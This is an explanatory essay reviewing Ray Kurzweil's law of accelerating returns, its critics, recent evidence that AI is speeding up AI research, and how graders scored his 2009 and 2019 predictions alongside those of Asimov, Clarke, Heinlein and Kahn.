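Other critics complain about the trends Kurzweil leaves out. Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, recalls debating him in 2008 and reminding the audience of fields that had made little progress, such as the treatment of schizophrenia. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil sees exponential curves everywhere. Restricting the law to information technologies answers part of this complaint, but then the law can't support forecasts about health until someone shows that progress in health follows the same pattern as progress in computing.

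### Which trends held and which broke

Some critics expected computing itself to level off. In *Singularity draft review* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin noted that on current trends transistors would be smaller than atoms within about 15 years, and that the industry had plans for perhaps another hundredfold gain. He also reported Kurzweil's reply that new paradigms would take over, as they had before.

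Chip clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, was already levelling off. A reader commenting on *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), the first version of Quiggin's review, pointed out that Intel's fastest processor ran at 3.0 gigahertz in November 2002 and only 3.8 two years later. Today's fastest desktop chips peak at around 6, so clock speed has not doubled in the more than twenty years since. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, which let engineers run them faster without overheating the chip. According to Luu, the coming end of this effect was so widely known that undergraduate courses covered it, and Kurzweil missed it because he looked at the shape of the curve and ignored the underlying engineering.

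Chip makers responded by putting many processors on one chip, and graphics cards took this furthest. Kurzweil's theory predicts this kind of switch, and it suited neural networks, whose calculations split easily into parallel parts. The switch kept price-performance growing, but more slowly than before.

Genome sequencing fits the theory better than computing does, at least for a while. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $7 million in late 2007. Laboratories then adopted machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once, and within four years the cost was below $8,000. A new method had replaced an exhausted one, as Kurzweil said it would. But the cost then fell much more slowly, to about $1,200 in 2015 and about $500 in 2022. A forecaster who expected the pace of 2007 to 2011 to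 continue would have predicted a genome for about $10 by late 2015.

Life expectancy never followed the law. Luu quotes Kurzweil saying in 2001 that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and would be adding more than a year every year within ten years. Life expectancy was then rising by about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. American life expectancy was 78.7 years in 2011 and 79.0 in 2024. Luu notes that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the turning point to 2029.

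### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published the best-known critique of the law in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They argued that the software for a singularity would require a detailed scientific understanding of human cognition, and that such understanding doesn't grow exponentially. In a passage that Walsh quotes, they describe a "complexity brake," in which, as researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and their theories become more complicated. In terms of the equation above, they were arguing that p is below 1.

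Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that Allen and Greaves had overestimated the complexity of the brain. The human genome, compressed to remove repetition, holds about 50 million bytes of information, and he attributed about half of that to the brain. He concluded that the brain's design must be simpler than some existing software, with the same patterns repeated an enormous number of times. He also denied that software improves slowly, citing a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

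The genome argument doesn't show that the brain is easy to understand. A short set of instructions can produce something that takes centuries to explain, and an adult brain contains decades of learning that the genome never specified. One planning problem is also weak evidence about software in general. The complexity brake still seems a fair description of neuroscience, but AI researchers have largely avoided it. Allen and Greaves were wrong about what AI required, since deep learning produced capable systems before anyone understood cognition.

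Walsh's own version of the objection, which doesn't depend on the brain, is that if each generation of an AI system improves by only half as much as the one before, the system can improve itself forever and never exceed twice its starting intelligence. He added that deep learning had not improved itself, because people had worked hard for every advance in the algorithms, which was accurate in 2016. Walsh still expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, but he disputed the runaway growth that was supposed to follow.

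### Whether cheap computing speeds up the economy

Quiggin took the growth of computing power more seriously than most of Kurzweil's critics and asked how it would affect everything else. His answer depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how much more computation people buy when its price falls. If the elasticity is constant at e, each halving of the price multiplies total spending on computation by 2^(e − 1). After ten halvings, spending is 32 times its original level if e is 1.5 and 1/32 of that level if e is 0.5.

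In the first case, computing makes up a growing share of the economy, which begins to grow at roughly computing's pace. In the second, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy carries on as before. Steady growth of about 3% a year continues only if the elasticity stays very close to one, which Quiggin called a knife-edge. In 2005 he judged that the elasticity was slightly above one. He was not convinced that the singularity was near, but he would not rule it out.

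Quiggin has since republished the review twice. In the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) says that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away, though he didn't calculate such a date in the old review. The November version, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), applies the elasticity argument to the money now going into data centres. He thinks it is a bit more plausible that AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, in which case investors will lose most of that money. So far, spending on training AI has risen as computation has become cheaper, which is what an elasticity above one would produce. But investors are paying in advance for demand they expect, so their spending doesn't yet show what customers will buy.

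Nordhaus turned this kind of reasoning into a set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper that he revised and published in 2021. If information technology were about to drive runaway growth, statistics should show early signs, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. Five of his seven tests were negative. The other two found trends in the predicted direction, but so weak that extending them put the singularity around 2100. His data predate the current AI boom, and national statistics would be slow to reflect a new technology, so the tests are poor at detecting human-level AI in a laboratory. They are a fairer check on Kurzweil's claim that accelerating technology was already on the way to transforming ordinary life.

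### AI that speeds up AI research

The newest evidence of acceleration comes from AI systems rather than chips. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found that the length of task AI agents can complete was doubling in under four months, compared with nearly eight before 2024. Kurzweil claimed that doubling times for computers were shortening in the same way. The analysis forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

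Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more formally. The research group fitted eight kinds of curve, including a hyperbolic curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, to four measures of AI ability. It then checked how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best description was two straight lines, one for ordinary models and a line two to three times as steep for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so it is not yet clear from the data whether the pace changed once or keeps increasing.

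The three measures that sped up draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Aaronson, the earlier sceptic, works in a related field. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes him writing in September that the singularity seems to have started already and is "just wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson still unloads his own dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

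METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bears most directly on Kurzweil's feedback loop. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

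Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. "Twice as fast" also refers to points on an index that combines many tests and, as Walsh warns, the same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another.

In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa separately reached a similar figure from Anthropic's report that its code output had increased eightfold. Under one standard economic model, if researchers used to spend half their time coding, their total output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, which others at METR don't share.

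In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit from reasoning training as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and before AI agents were good enough to help much with research. Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. This explanation is compatible with METR's own finding that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If it is right, progress in 2027 should be fast but steady, whereas a feedback loop should make it faster still.

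If METR is right, the result supports Kurzweil's general idea that tools help to build better tools. He wrote in 2004 that progress would keep accelerating once technology took control of its own development. The result gives much less support to the mechanism he proposed, ever cheaper computation, because improvement in hardware price-performance has slowed and METR ruled out training computation as the cause. AI that does part of AI research is closer to an early stage of Good's intelligence explosion, with people still in charge.

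How far the process will go depends again on p, and on whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the evidence that matters most for judging whether the acceleration will last.

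## Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019 and how they were scored

Many of Kurzweil's dates have passed, so readers can judge him as a forecaster without settling the argument over accelerating returns. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct. Two groups of volunteers graded the same 2009 chapter and arrived at 42% and 30%. Luu, the engineer who criticized Kurzweil's curve fitting, arrived at 7% using a different list of predictions.

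The graders disagreed mainly about how to interpret Kurzweil's wording, and seldom about what the world was like in 2009. Differences in interpretation can change a score by tens of percentage points.

### From a chapter to a percentage

Anyone who scores the book has to decide which sentences are predictions, because Kurzweil mixes forecasts with fiction. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, gives an example in *IEEE Spectrum*. In the main text, Kurzweil suggested that drugs which stop tumours from growing blood vessels would help reduce cancer. In an imaginary conversation, a woman from the future tells him that bioengineered treatments, especially these drugs, have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and he answers that he wasn't willing to predict that. A grader will record a bad miss if the conversation counts and a modest success if it doesn't.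 Other sentences only look like predictions. In the chapter on 2019, Kurzweil writes that scientists now fully recognize that the brain has many specialized regions, which anatomists had known for well over a century.

Graders also have to choose how finely to divide the text. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford who organized the two largest studies, counted this as two predictions. One grader, who had marked the first false and the second true, objected to the split in the comments on Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). It gave Kurzweil half marks even though nobody had built the intelligent roads. Splitting can also lower his score, because if four statements all depend on a technology that never caught on, one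 mistake is counted as four.

Kurzweil attached years to his predictions, but he says he was really predicting by decade. He counts a prediction as "essentially correct" if it is likely to come true within a year or a couple of years of the deadline. To defend this rule, he cites the plot of a film he was making, in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 but passes in 2033. He would lose his bet with Kapor, but he thinks his vision of the future would still have been right. When he applied the rule in 2010, some of the predictions had not yet come true, so he was using new forecasts to grade old ones. Armstrong gave him until 2011, reasoning that Kurzweil had forced many of his predictions into a ten-year format.

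Many of the predictions are partly right, so the score depends on how those are counted. Kurzweil rated 78% of his predictions "entirely correct", 86% at least "essentially correct", and 98% at least "partially correct". Armstrong's main group rated 27% "true" and 42% either "true" or "weakly true". Kurzweil gave no probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score for him or check his calibration.

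Finally, the choice of grader can affect the score. Kurzweil is at a disadvantage in grading his own predictions because he knows what he meant, while readers in 1999 had only what he wrote. Armstrong recruited volunteers from Less Wrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI and forecasting, and from a Reddit forum about futurology. These volunteers may be unusually well informed or unusually hard to please. One commenter suggested a check that would work for any group, in which half the graders see the opposite statement, for example that a technology will *not* be common. If both halves tend to agree with whichever statement they see, the wording is too loose to test.

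### The scores

In the table, "right" includes "essentially correct" and "weakly true", and "wrong" includes "weakly false".

| Grading | Predictions for | Items | Right | Partial or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
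| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |
| Luu, 2022 | 1985 to 2019 | 59 | 7% | left out | 93% |

Kurzweil first scored his predictions for 2009 in reply to Michael Anissimov, a blogger who had listed seven that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil answered that he had made 108. He rated 89 entirely correct, 13 essentially correct, 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off and 1, which he said was tongue in cheek, just wrong. By October he had divided the same material into 147 predictions and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. This added 39 predictions to the list but only 25 to the number he rated entirely or essentially correct, which rose from 102 to 127.

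Kurzweil's October essay explains each verdict, which is more than most forecasters do, and the explanations show how generous he was. He had predicted that many flying weapons would be the size of small birds or smaller, and he marked this essentially correct. His main example in military service was the Raven, a surveillance drone with a wingspan of 4.5 feet, and the bird-sized aircraft he cited was still in development. He also marked as correct his prediction that computer databases would hold patients' lifetime records, at a time when about 38% of American doctors in office practice used even a partial electronic system. He pointed out that the prediction didn't say the practice would be common. He also cited products from 2010 as evidence for predictions about 2009. He was stricter about his prediction that diagnosis would "almost always" involve an expert system, which he marked only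 "partially correct" because "almost always" was too strong.

Eighteen people volunteered for Armstrong's 2013 study, and nine of them did the grading. Each received the 172 statements in a different random order and marked them on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong's rules, set out in a second post also called *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), were fairly strict about meaning. A prediction counted only if somebody who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. Graders had to decide what words like "many" and "routinely" would have meant to a reader at the time, without giving Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. But they were not to mark him down for obvious predictions, so "computers will get faster" would have earned full marks.

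The nine volunteers made 531 judgements: 146 true, 82 weakly true, 58 undecided, 73 weakly false and 172 false. Armstrong's figure of 42% for true or weakly true is the sum of two rounded percentages, and the raw counts give 43%. One volunteer graded all 172 statements, supplying about a third of the judgements, but giving every grader equal weight changed the shares by only about one percentage point. The study is much weaker on individual predictions, because each was graded by only about three people.

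Volunteers on Youtopia, a website where people earned points for good works, graded the predictions more harshly. They made 204 judgements under nearly the same rules, but they picked which statements to grade, and nobody told them to ignore neighbouring statements. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, give this result less weight because it lacked blinding and randomization. They consider the other group's 42% impressive because the predictions were often quite specific. Neither group tested how well an ordinary informed person's predictions would have scored, which is needed to judge how impressive 42% is.

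Armstrong recruited a larger group to grade the predictions about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results of 3,078 judgements by 34 people: 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false (the total is 101% because of rounding). Each statement received about 29 judgements, so the study is much more reliable than the first. A commenter on Armstrong's instructions page, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, worried that somebody would read the scale backwards. Probably nobody did, since there were five statements that every grader marked false.

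Luu objects that adding up judgements doesn't show what share of the *predictions* came true. Averaging the marks for each statement instead gives only 3 "true" statements out of 105. Luu's objection is fair as a point about what the 12% means, but it doesn't make Kurzweil's record worse. Averaging pulls every statement people disagree on towards the middle of the scale, so it also gives only 32 "false" statements, or 30%.

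Luu's 7% comes from judging 4 of 59 predictions correct. Luu was checking an article in which Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeated the 86% figure and cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. That list draws on several books and covers dates from 1985 to 2019, whereas Kurzweil's 86% refers only to 2009. So the 7% shows that Diamandis's evidence didn't support the claim, but Luu and Kurzweil weren't scoring the same set of predictions.

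The list also paraphrases Kurzweil, which matters when the grader is strict about wording. One entry reads that by 2019 "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use". Luu marked it wrong because neural networks were in wide use but genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection, were not. Although this seems harsh, given how few people in 1999 expected neural networks to take over AI, Kurzweil made a bolder claim in the book. He predicted that these two methods would take up the majority of the world's computation, which was false in 2019 even for neural networks alone.

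### One sentence under several rules

Kurzweil found twice as many successes for 2009 as Armstrong's volunteers did. Both allowed about two extra years beyond the deadline, so most of the gap must come from how they interpreted the predictions. For example, Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including wristwatches, rings and earrings.

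Kurzweil marked this prediction correct. He counts any device with a processor that serves an individual as a personal computer, including phones, music players and hearing aids. He counts a device in a pocket as embedded in clothing, and his evidence includes a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also cites a running shoe with a microprocessor in the sole, which fits the wording much better but was hardly common.

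A grader who splits the sentence would score it 50%, because the part about sizes and shapes is true and the part about clothing and jewellery is false. The sentence scores zero under Luu's rule that every part must be true. A grader who kept it whole could reasonably choose either "weakly true" or "weakly false" on Armstrong's five-point scale, and the published totals count the first as true and the second as false. The sentence does worse on Armstrong's profit test, because an investor who believed it in 1999 might have put money into computerized rings and jackets and would probably have lost it, while phone makers made large profits.

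The prediction looks better with a 2019 deadline, because by then about one in five American adults wore a smartwatch or fitness tracker. A lenient grader could accept the wristwatches, though not the earrings. But if any device with a chip counts as a computer, Kurzweil was partly describing technology that already existed, since digital watches and some hearing aids contained chips in 1999.

### Loopholes and literal readings

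Rennie makes this complaint about Kurzweil's predictions in general, writing that most have "so many loopholes that they border on the unfalsifiable". In a 2005 talk, for example, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. They would be embedded in clothing and the environment, and images would go straight to the retina. Taken literally, this was wrong. If he only meant that phones and other small devices would take over much of what desktop computers did, it was already largely true when he said it, because BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002.

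Rennie also noticed that Kurzweil changes how he interprets his predictions to suit the case. Kurzweil defended his prediction of eyeglass displays by pointing out that he never said they would be common, so a few military and industrial products were enough. But he had said that three-dimensional chips and translating telephones would be in common use by 2009. He argued that stacked chips were already widespread, but they were still a niche product. A 2008 market survey projected that they would reach only about a quarter of the memory market by 2015, and 6% of the market for other chips. For the telephones, he cited apps that had appeared in the last months of 2009.

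Kurzweil replied that his critics pick out a handful of failures, ignore everything else, and suffer from "myopic interpretations" of his words and of current technology. He complained that one commentator had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, leaving out nearly all of the 127 he counts as successes. He is right that such selection is a problem. Anissimov's list of seven failures is almost no evidence of a hit rate, because a forecaster with 94% accuracy would also have about seven failures in 108 predictions. Armstrong's volunteers avoided this problem by grading the whole list, and they still found slightly more false predictions than true ones.

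The complaint about literal reading is somewhat fair when applied to Luu, but less so when applied to the volunteers, who had two years of grace and could answer "weakly true" whenever a prediction was roughly right. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought Kurzweil's best reply would be that the graders didn't know enough about the technology of 2009, and proposed showing them his evidence to see how many changed their minds. That would be a good experiment, because some graders might not have known that the US Army used displays that project onto the retina, though other evidence, such as the jacket with 18 pockets, would probably not persuade them.

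Armstrong and colleagues think the gap between Kurzweil's self-assessment and the other scores suggests that he makes poor use of feedback, since a forecaster who marks his misses as hits has no reason to change how he forecasts. They advise paying more attention to his model of exponential trends in computing than to his personal judgement. This advice is reasonable for computing, but his model also led him to expect exponential progress in medicine, where his predictions did badly.

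### Which kinds of prediction came true

The graders in 2020 gave their highest mark to Kurzweil's prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue in 2019. Armstrong argues that this prediction is less trivial than it looks, because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes, but making it required no knowledge of technology. The second-highest mark went to a more impressive prediction, that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, but privacy would remain a major political issue because databases would record practically everyone's every move. This describes 2019 well, and Kurzweil wrote it before smartphones or social networks were widespread.

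He also did well on portable computers and networks. He predicted that people would mainly use portable machines by 2009, and laptops overtook desktops in worldwide sales in the third quarter of 2008, by 38.6 million to 38.5 million. He expected personal devices to store data in chips with no moving parts, and most did. His predictions about software tended to come true late. Another commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, writing around 2020, noted that speech recognition and translation apps had become good enough for ordinary use only in the previous few years. The commenter thought Kurzweil had consistently overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software.

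Kurzweil did worst on virtual reality, the subject of all five statements that the 2020 graders unanimously marked false. He predicted that by 2019 phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye, and that people could be fooled about whether a caller was in the room. He also predicted that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available, and that people would use it for medical examinations and for sex, often preferring it even with a human partner nearby. One mistake about how quickly virtual reality would improve accounts for all five failures, so his 2019 score exaggerates how many separate things he got wrong.

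The pattern probably arises because software spreads cheaply to devices people already own. Virtual reality requires them to buy and wear a headset, and a new treatment has to work in the human body and pass years of trials.

Kurzweil's predictions about handling medical information, such as remote consultations and computer analysis of scans, were reasonably good, but his predictions about curing people were not. He marked as correct his prediction that bioengineered treatments would have reduced the toll of cancer and heart disease by 2009. Deaths had fallen, with the American death rate from heart disease going from 259.9 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 211.0 in 2006. But he attributed the fall mainly to better imaging and to drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure, only some of which he called early examples of bioengineering. Bioengineering therefore played a small part in the result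 he had predicted.

His predictions about lifespan failed by the widest margin. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted that the expected human lifespan would be "over one hundred" by 2019 and 120 by 2029. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares the first prediction with an American life expectancy of 78.9 years, and cites a report that it had fallen for three years in a row. American life expectancy was 76.7 years in 1999, so reaching 100 by 2019 required a rise of more than 23 years. The actual rise was about two years.

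Kurzweil's other longevity prediction is that life expectancy will one day rise by more than a year every year. He has clarified that he means the years a person has left, not life expectancy at birth, so somebody who survives a year would have more time ahead than before. This version is harder to check against published statistics, but if it were about to come true, death rates among older people would be dropping steeply and ordinary life expectancy would be rising much faster than it is.

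### Chess and the internet

Admirers usually start with two predictions from Kurzweil's first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990). AI for Good, a United Nations platform, recalls that he foresaw a computer's victory at chess and the explosive growth of the internet, which then had only 2.6 million users. Kurzweil objects when his critics pick examples selectively, and his admirers do the same here, but both predictions were real successes.

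Kurzweil says he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, while Luu gives the date as 2000. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so the prediction was correct either way. The question suited his method, because chess programs have numerical ratings that had been rising for years, and the champion's rating was a fixed target. Kurzweil deserves credit for the date more than for the idea, which wasn't outlandish by the time the book came out, since a computer called Deep Thought had already beaten a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988.

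Kurzweil wrote that early in the 21st century people would carry portable computers with wireless connections to international networks of libraries and databases. Rennie replies that in 1990 "you just needed to be French" to see something similar. France had been giving telephone subscribers free Minitel terminals since 1981, and subscribers used almost three million of them to look up phone numbers, buy train tickets and chat with strangers. In the United States, about 40 online services had 750,000 customers in 1987. William Gibson, who has said he knew nothing about computers when he wrote *Neuromancer*, had popularized the word "cyberspace" with that novel in 1984.

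Kurzweil didn't invent the idea of an online society, but Rennie's own evidence shows that its success was in doubt. Rennie quotes a 1987 *New York Times* article that said the vision of Americans reading news and paying bills on home computers had "proved illusory". Kurzweil deserves some credit for predicting otherwise, and he was also right about the wireless connections.

He also claims to have foreseen that decentralized communications would bring down the Soviet Union, which is harder to believe. He says he wrote the book in the mid-1980s, but it appeared in 1990, after the Berlin Wall had fallen, and historians give many other reasons for the Soviet collapse.

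### Whether he was right but ten years early

Kurzweil's defenders often say that he is right about what will happen and only about ten years early. Some of his predictions for 2009 looked much better in 2019, when translation apps were common and most flash memory used stacked chips. His claim that unmanned aircraft would dominate warfare, which he marked correct in 2010, fits the recent fighting in Ukraine far better than it fit the war in Afghanistan.

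However, almost any forecaster would score better with a later deadline, because most of these predictions say that some technology will exist or be common, and such a statement usually stays true once it becomes true. The defence is testable only if it includes an estimate of how late he is. His predictions might all be ten years early, or everything might take twice as long as he expects. In both cases his predictions for 2009 would come true in 2019, but his predictions for 2019 would come true in 2029 in the first case and 2039 in the second.

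Neither version fits the individual cases well:

| Prediction | Due | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer with 20 million billion calculations per second | 2009 | IBM's Sequoia, 2012 | 3 years |
| People forming relationships with artificial personalities | 2019 | Widespread from about 2023 | About 4 years |
| Translating telephones in common use | 2009 | Common by the late 2010s | About 10 years |
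| Most text created by speech recognition | 2009 | Not true in 2026 | Over 17 years |
| Fully convincing artificial touch | 2019 | Not true in 2026 | Over 7 years |
| A $1,000 computer that matches his figure for the brain | 2019 | 2035 to 2046 at the recent pace | 16 to 27 years |
| Life expectancy over 100 | 2019 | About two centuries away at the recent American pace | About two centuries |

Kurzweil was a few years early about the largest computers and about software that people talk to, and far too early about the human body. Adding ten years to his dates therefore doesn't reliably correct them, because the right adjustment depends on the subject. Kurzweil says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, and for that purpose even a short delay can be serious. Rennie pointed out that a business that had relied on Kurzweil's dates for self-driving cars or speech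 translation could have been in trouble.

Saying that Kurzweil's predictions were merely early can also hide a mistake about how the technology would work. He expected cars to drive themselves on intelligent roads. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but they run on ordinary streets because engineers put the sensors and intelligence in the car. A government that had rebuilt its highways based on his prediction would have wasted its money.

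## How other futurists have scored

Graders have scored several forecasters besides Kurzweil, with results from 3% to 100%. These results are a poor measure of foresight because the forecasters chose different questions and the graders used different rules.

### Hit rates and baselines

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, bets against public claims he considers exaggerated. When Luu reviewed his record, Caplan had won all 23 bets that had come due. In one, the odds made him a hundred-to-one favourite. In another, he bet in 2008 that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline. Caplan is good at spotting claims that will fail, but his method would not have predicted new technologies such as the smartphone.

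A hit rate needs a baseline, the score that an ordinary informed person or a simple rule would have got on the same questions. Suppose one forecaster gets 90% right on easy questions, where an ordinary informed person would get 95%. Another gets 50% right on hard questions, where that person would get 10%. A simple measure of skill compares the forecaster's gain over the baseline with the largest gain possible:

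skill = (hit rate − baseline) / (100% − baseline)

The forecaster with 90% has a skill of −1, which is worse than no skill, and the one with 50% has a skill of 0.44.

The right baseline for a futurist's score depends on the kind of predictions they make. A coin would get half of all yes-or-no questions right, but 50% doesn't work as a baseline for everyone because futurists write their own statements and nearly always say that something *will* happen. Someone who invented detailed future gadgets at random would be wrong about almost all of them, while someone who predicted that existing trends would continue a little further would usually be right.

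The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by comparing experts' predictions with those of simple formulas on the same questions. His experts made about 28,000 predictions, mostly about politics and economics. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than formulas that predicted more of the same. Nobody has such a baseline for the predictions in Kurzweil's books.

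Brier scores can't reliably grade forecasts that lack probabilities. The score is the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes (lower is better), so a grader has to invent any probabilities the forecaster didn't give. If a forecaster writes that 100 things will happen and 50 do, a grader who takes "will" to mean 100% gets a Brier score of 0.50, twice the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything, while a grader who takes it to mean 70% gets 0.29.

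### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky looked for forecasters who had not become famous by being right. In 2022 Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a small consultancy, Arb Research, to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Arb ignored their fiction and collected 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction.

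Arb's staff and contractors picked out the predictions and marked each one right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned those the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The graders also rated each prediction's difficulty on five levels: already generally known, expert consensus, speculative but on trend, above trend or oddly detailed, and "prescient, no trend to go off". Karnofsky's results cover predictions at least thirty years ahead and exclude ambiguous ones from the percentages. The rows for easier predictions and for the stricter count were calculated by adding and subtracting his figures.

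| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44% (23 of 52) | 47% (129 of 277) | 32% (19 of 60) |
| About technology alone | 73% (11 of 15) | 51% (85 of 167) | 41% (14 of 34) |
| Difficult (steps 4 and 5) | 48% (10 of 21) | 58% (14 of 24) | 6% (1 of 17) |
| Easier (steps 1 to 3) | 42% (13 of 31) | 45% (115 of 253) | 42% (18 of 43) |
| Difficult, about technology alone, and dated | 83% (5 of 6) | 55% (6 of 11) | 0% (0 of 1) |
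| All, counting ambiguous ones as wrong | 35% | 40% | 28% |

Karnofsky describes Asimov as about half right and Heinlein as closer to 35%, which is slightly higher than the scores in the table. Asimov impressed him most. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be working on a manned expedition. He also expected people to use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. But he thought ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road, and that the 2014 World's Fair, which never took place, would show ballet in a rotating 3-D cube.

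Clarke correctly predicted that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were, but in 1949 he wrongly expected robot explorers to be all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that medicine would conquer the common cold and in another that people would still be looking for a cure. Several of his correct predictions were that something probably impossible, such as time travel, would not happen.

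The three writers did almost equally well on the easier predictions. Heinlein did poorly overall because he got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right. This is some evidence that Asimov and Clarke had foresight that Heinlein lacked, but hindsight may have influenced the difficulty ratings. The graders assigned them decades later, when they could find out what had happened, and people rarely call a failed prediction "prescient". Clarke did better on his difficult predictions than on his easier ones, which suggests that the graders may have rated some predictions as harder because they came true.

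Some of the verdicts were also doubtful. Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb at first marked this correct. A reader objected that no such central computer controls the world's planes. Arb agreed to change the verdict to ambiguous and paid the reader $10 under its policy of rewarding corrections.

Karnofsky's way of choosing the writers is much better than starting from a list of famous successes, but it doesn't completely remove selection effects. Science fiction whose technology soon looks ridiculous may be less likely to become a classic, so the writers who stayed famous could be better forecasters than their forgotten rivals. Asimov had also written a great deal about real science, so his record doesn't show how well an ordinary thoughtful person would have done.

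### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn was a nuclear strategist and professional forecaster who co-founded the Hudson Institute. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel grade the list and found that fewer than half of the innovations had come about in time.

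Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how eight experts independently marked each forecast from 1 to 5, with the marks labelled "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The rule was demanding, because a forecast that seven experts marked "Okay" and one marked "Not Yet" averaged 2.125 and failed.

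About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than about 50% in each of Albright's eight other fields, which included health, defence, aerospace and materials. The judges rated the forecasts of direct satellite broadcasts to homes and pervasive business use of computers among the best, and those of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining among the worst.

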